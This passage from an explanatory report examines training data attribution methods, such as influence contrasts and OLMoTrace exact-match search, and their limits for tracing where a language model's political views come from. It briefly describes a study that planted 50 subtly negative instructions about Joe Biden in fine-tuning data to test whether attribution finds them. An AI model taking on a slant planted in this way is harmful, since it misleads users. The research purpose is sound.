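contrast = influence on "rent control makes homes scarcer" − influence on "rent control makes homes more plentiful"

A document that only mentions rent control should raise both terms about equally, while one that takes a side should raise one term more than the other. Sindlinger and colleagues used contrasts like this and found them essential for two of their four grammatical patterns.

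In the clearest political test so far, described in *f-INE* (2025), researchers added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning dataset. Because they knew which examples they had planted, they could check whether an influence method found them despite the randomness of training. No such list exists for a slant that built up across billions of web pages. Methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

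*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, searching for exact matches in an index of the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo 2 model. For each answer, the system finds the longest word sequences that also appear in the training data, keeps the rarest ones and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds and needs no graphics chips, but it requires the complete training data and 40 terabytes of storage.

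Liu and colleagues warn that an OLMoTrace match is not evidence that the document caused the model's answer. If a model writes about "the means of production", OLMoTrace could return Marx, a textbook and a libertarian attack on Marx. It could also miss the real source if the model reworded the idea. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on longer passages of code after the names in them had changed. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the system on facts, creative writing and mathematics, not on political opinions.

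Searching the training data for documents on a subject can also miss the cause of a model's views on it. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's views on Supreme Court cases and its fine-tuning data, but one of the two datasets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10. Fine-tuning could still have changed the model's views through examples about something else. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on answers about country music moved the model's economic views to the right, and a search for documents about economics would not have found those answers.

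### Why none of these designs tests for reasoning

All of these methods are used to find the text or stage of training that changed an answer. They don't test whether the model reasoned, which depends on whether its answer would change if the evidence did. Suppose researchers removed every study of the minimum wage from the training data, and the retrained model stopped recommending a higher minimum wage. This wouldn't show whether the original model had weighed the studies or repeated their conclusions, because it would have needed the studies either way.

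Tracing has the same limitation. An influence function might rank a careful study of rent control first, but the score would not show whether the model had learned from the study's method or only from its summary. Checkpoints can't always separate the causes either, since a model might acquire a prejudice and the ability to judge evidence at the same time. A crossed design that measures only economic lean can't separate them either. If one tuning recipe made models more critical of markets, it could have taught them to take evidence more seriously or just to prefer one side.

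A crossed design could help if researchers measured how far each model's forecasts moved after they gave it studies with opposite results, as well as its political lean. A tuning recipe that taught models to weigh evidence should make them respond more to both results, while one that taught a political preference should make them respond more to the result that fits that preference.
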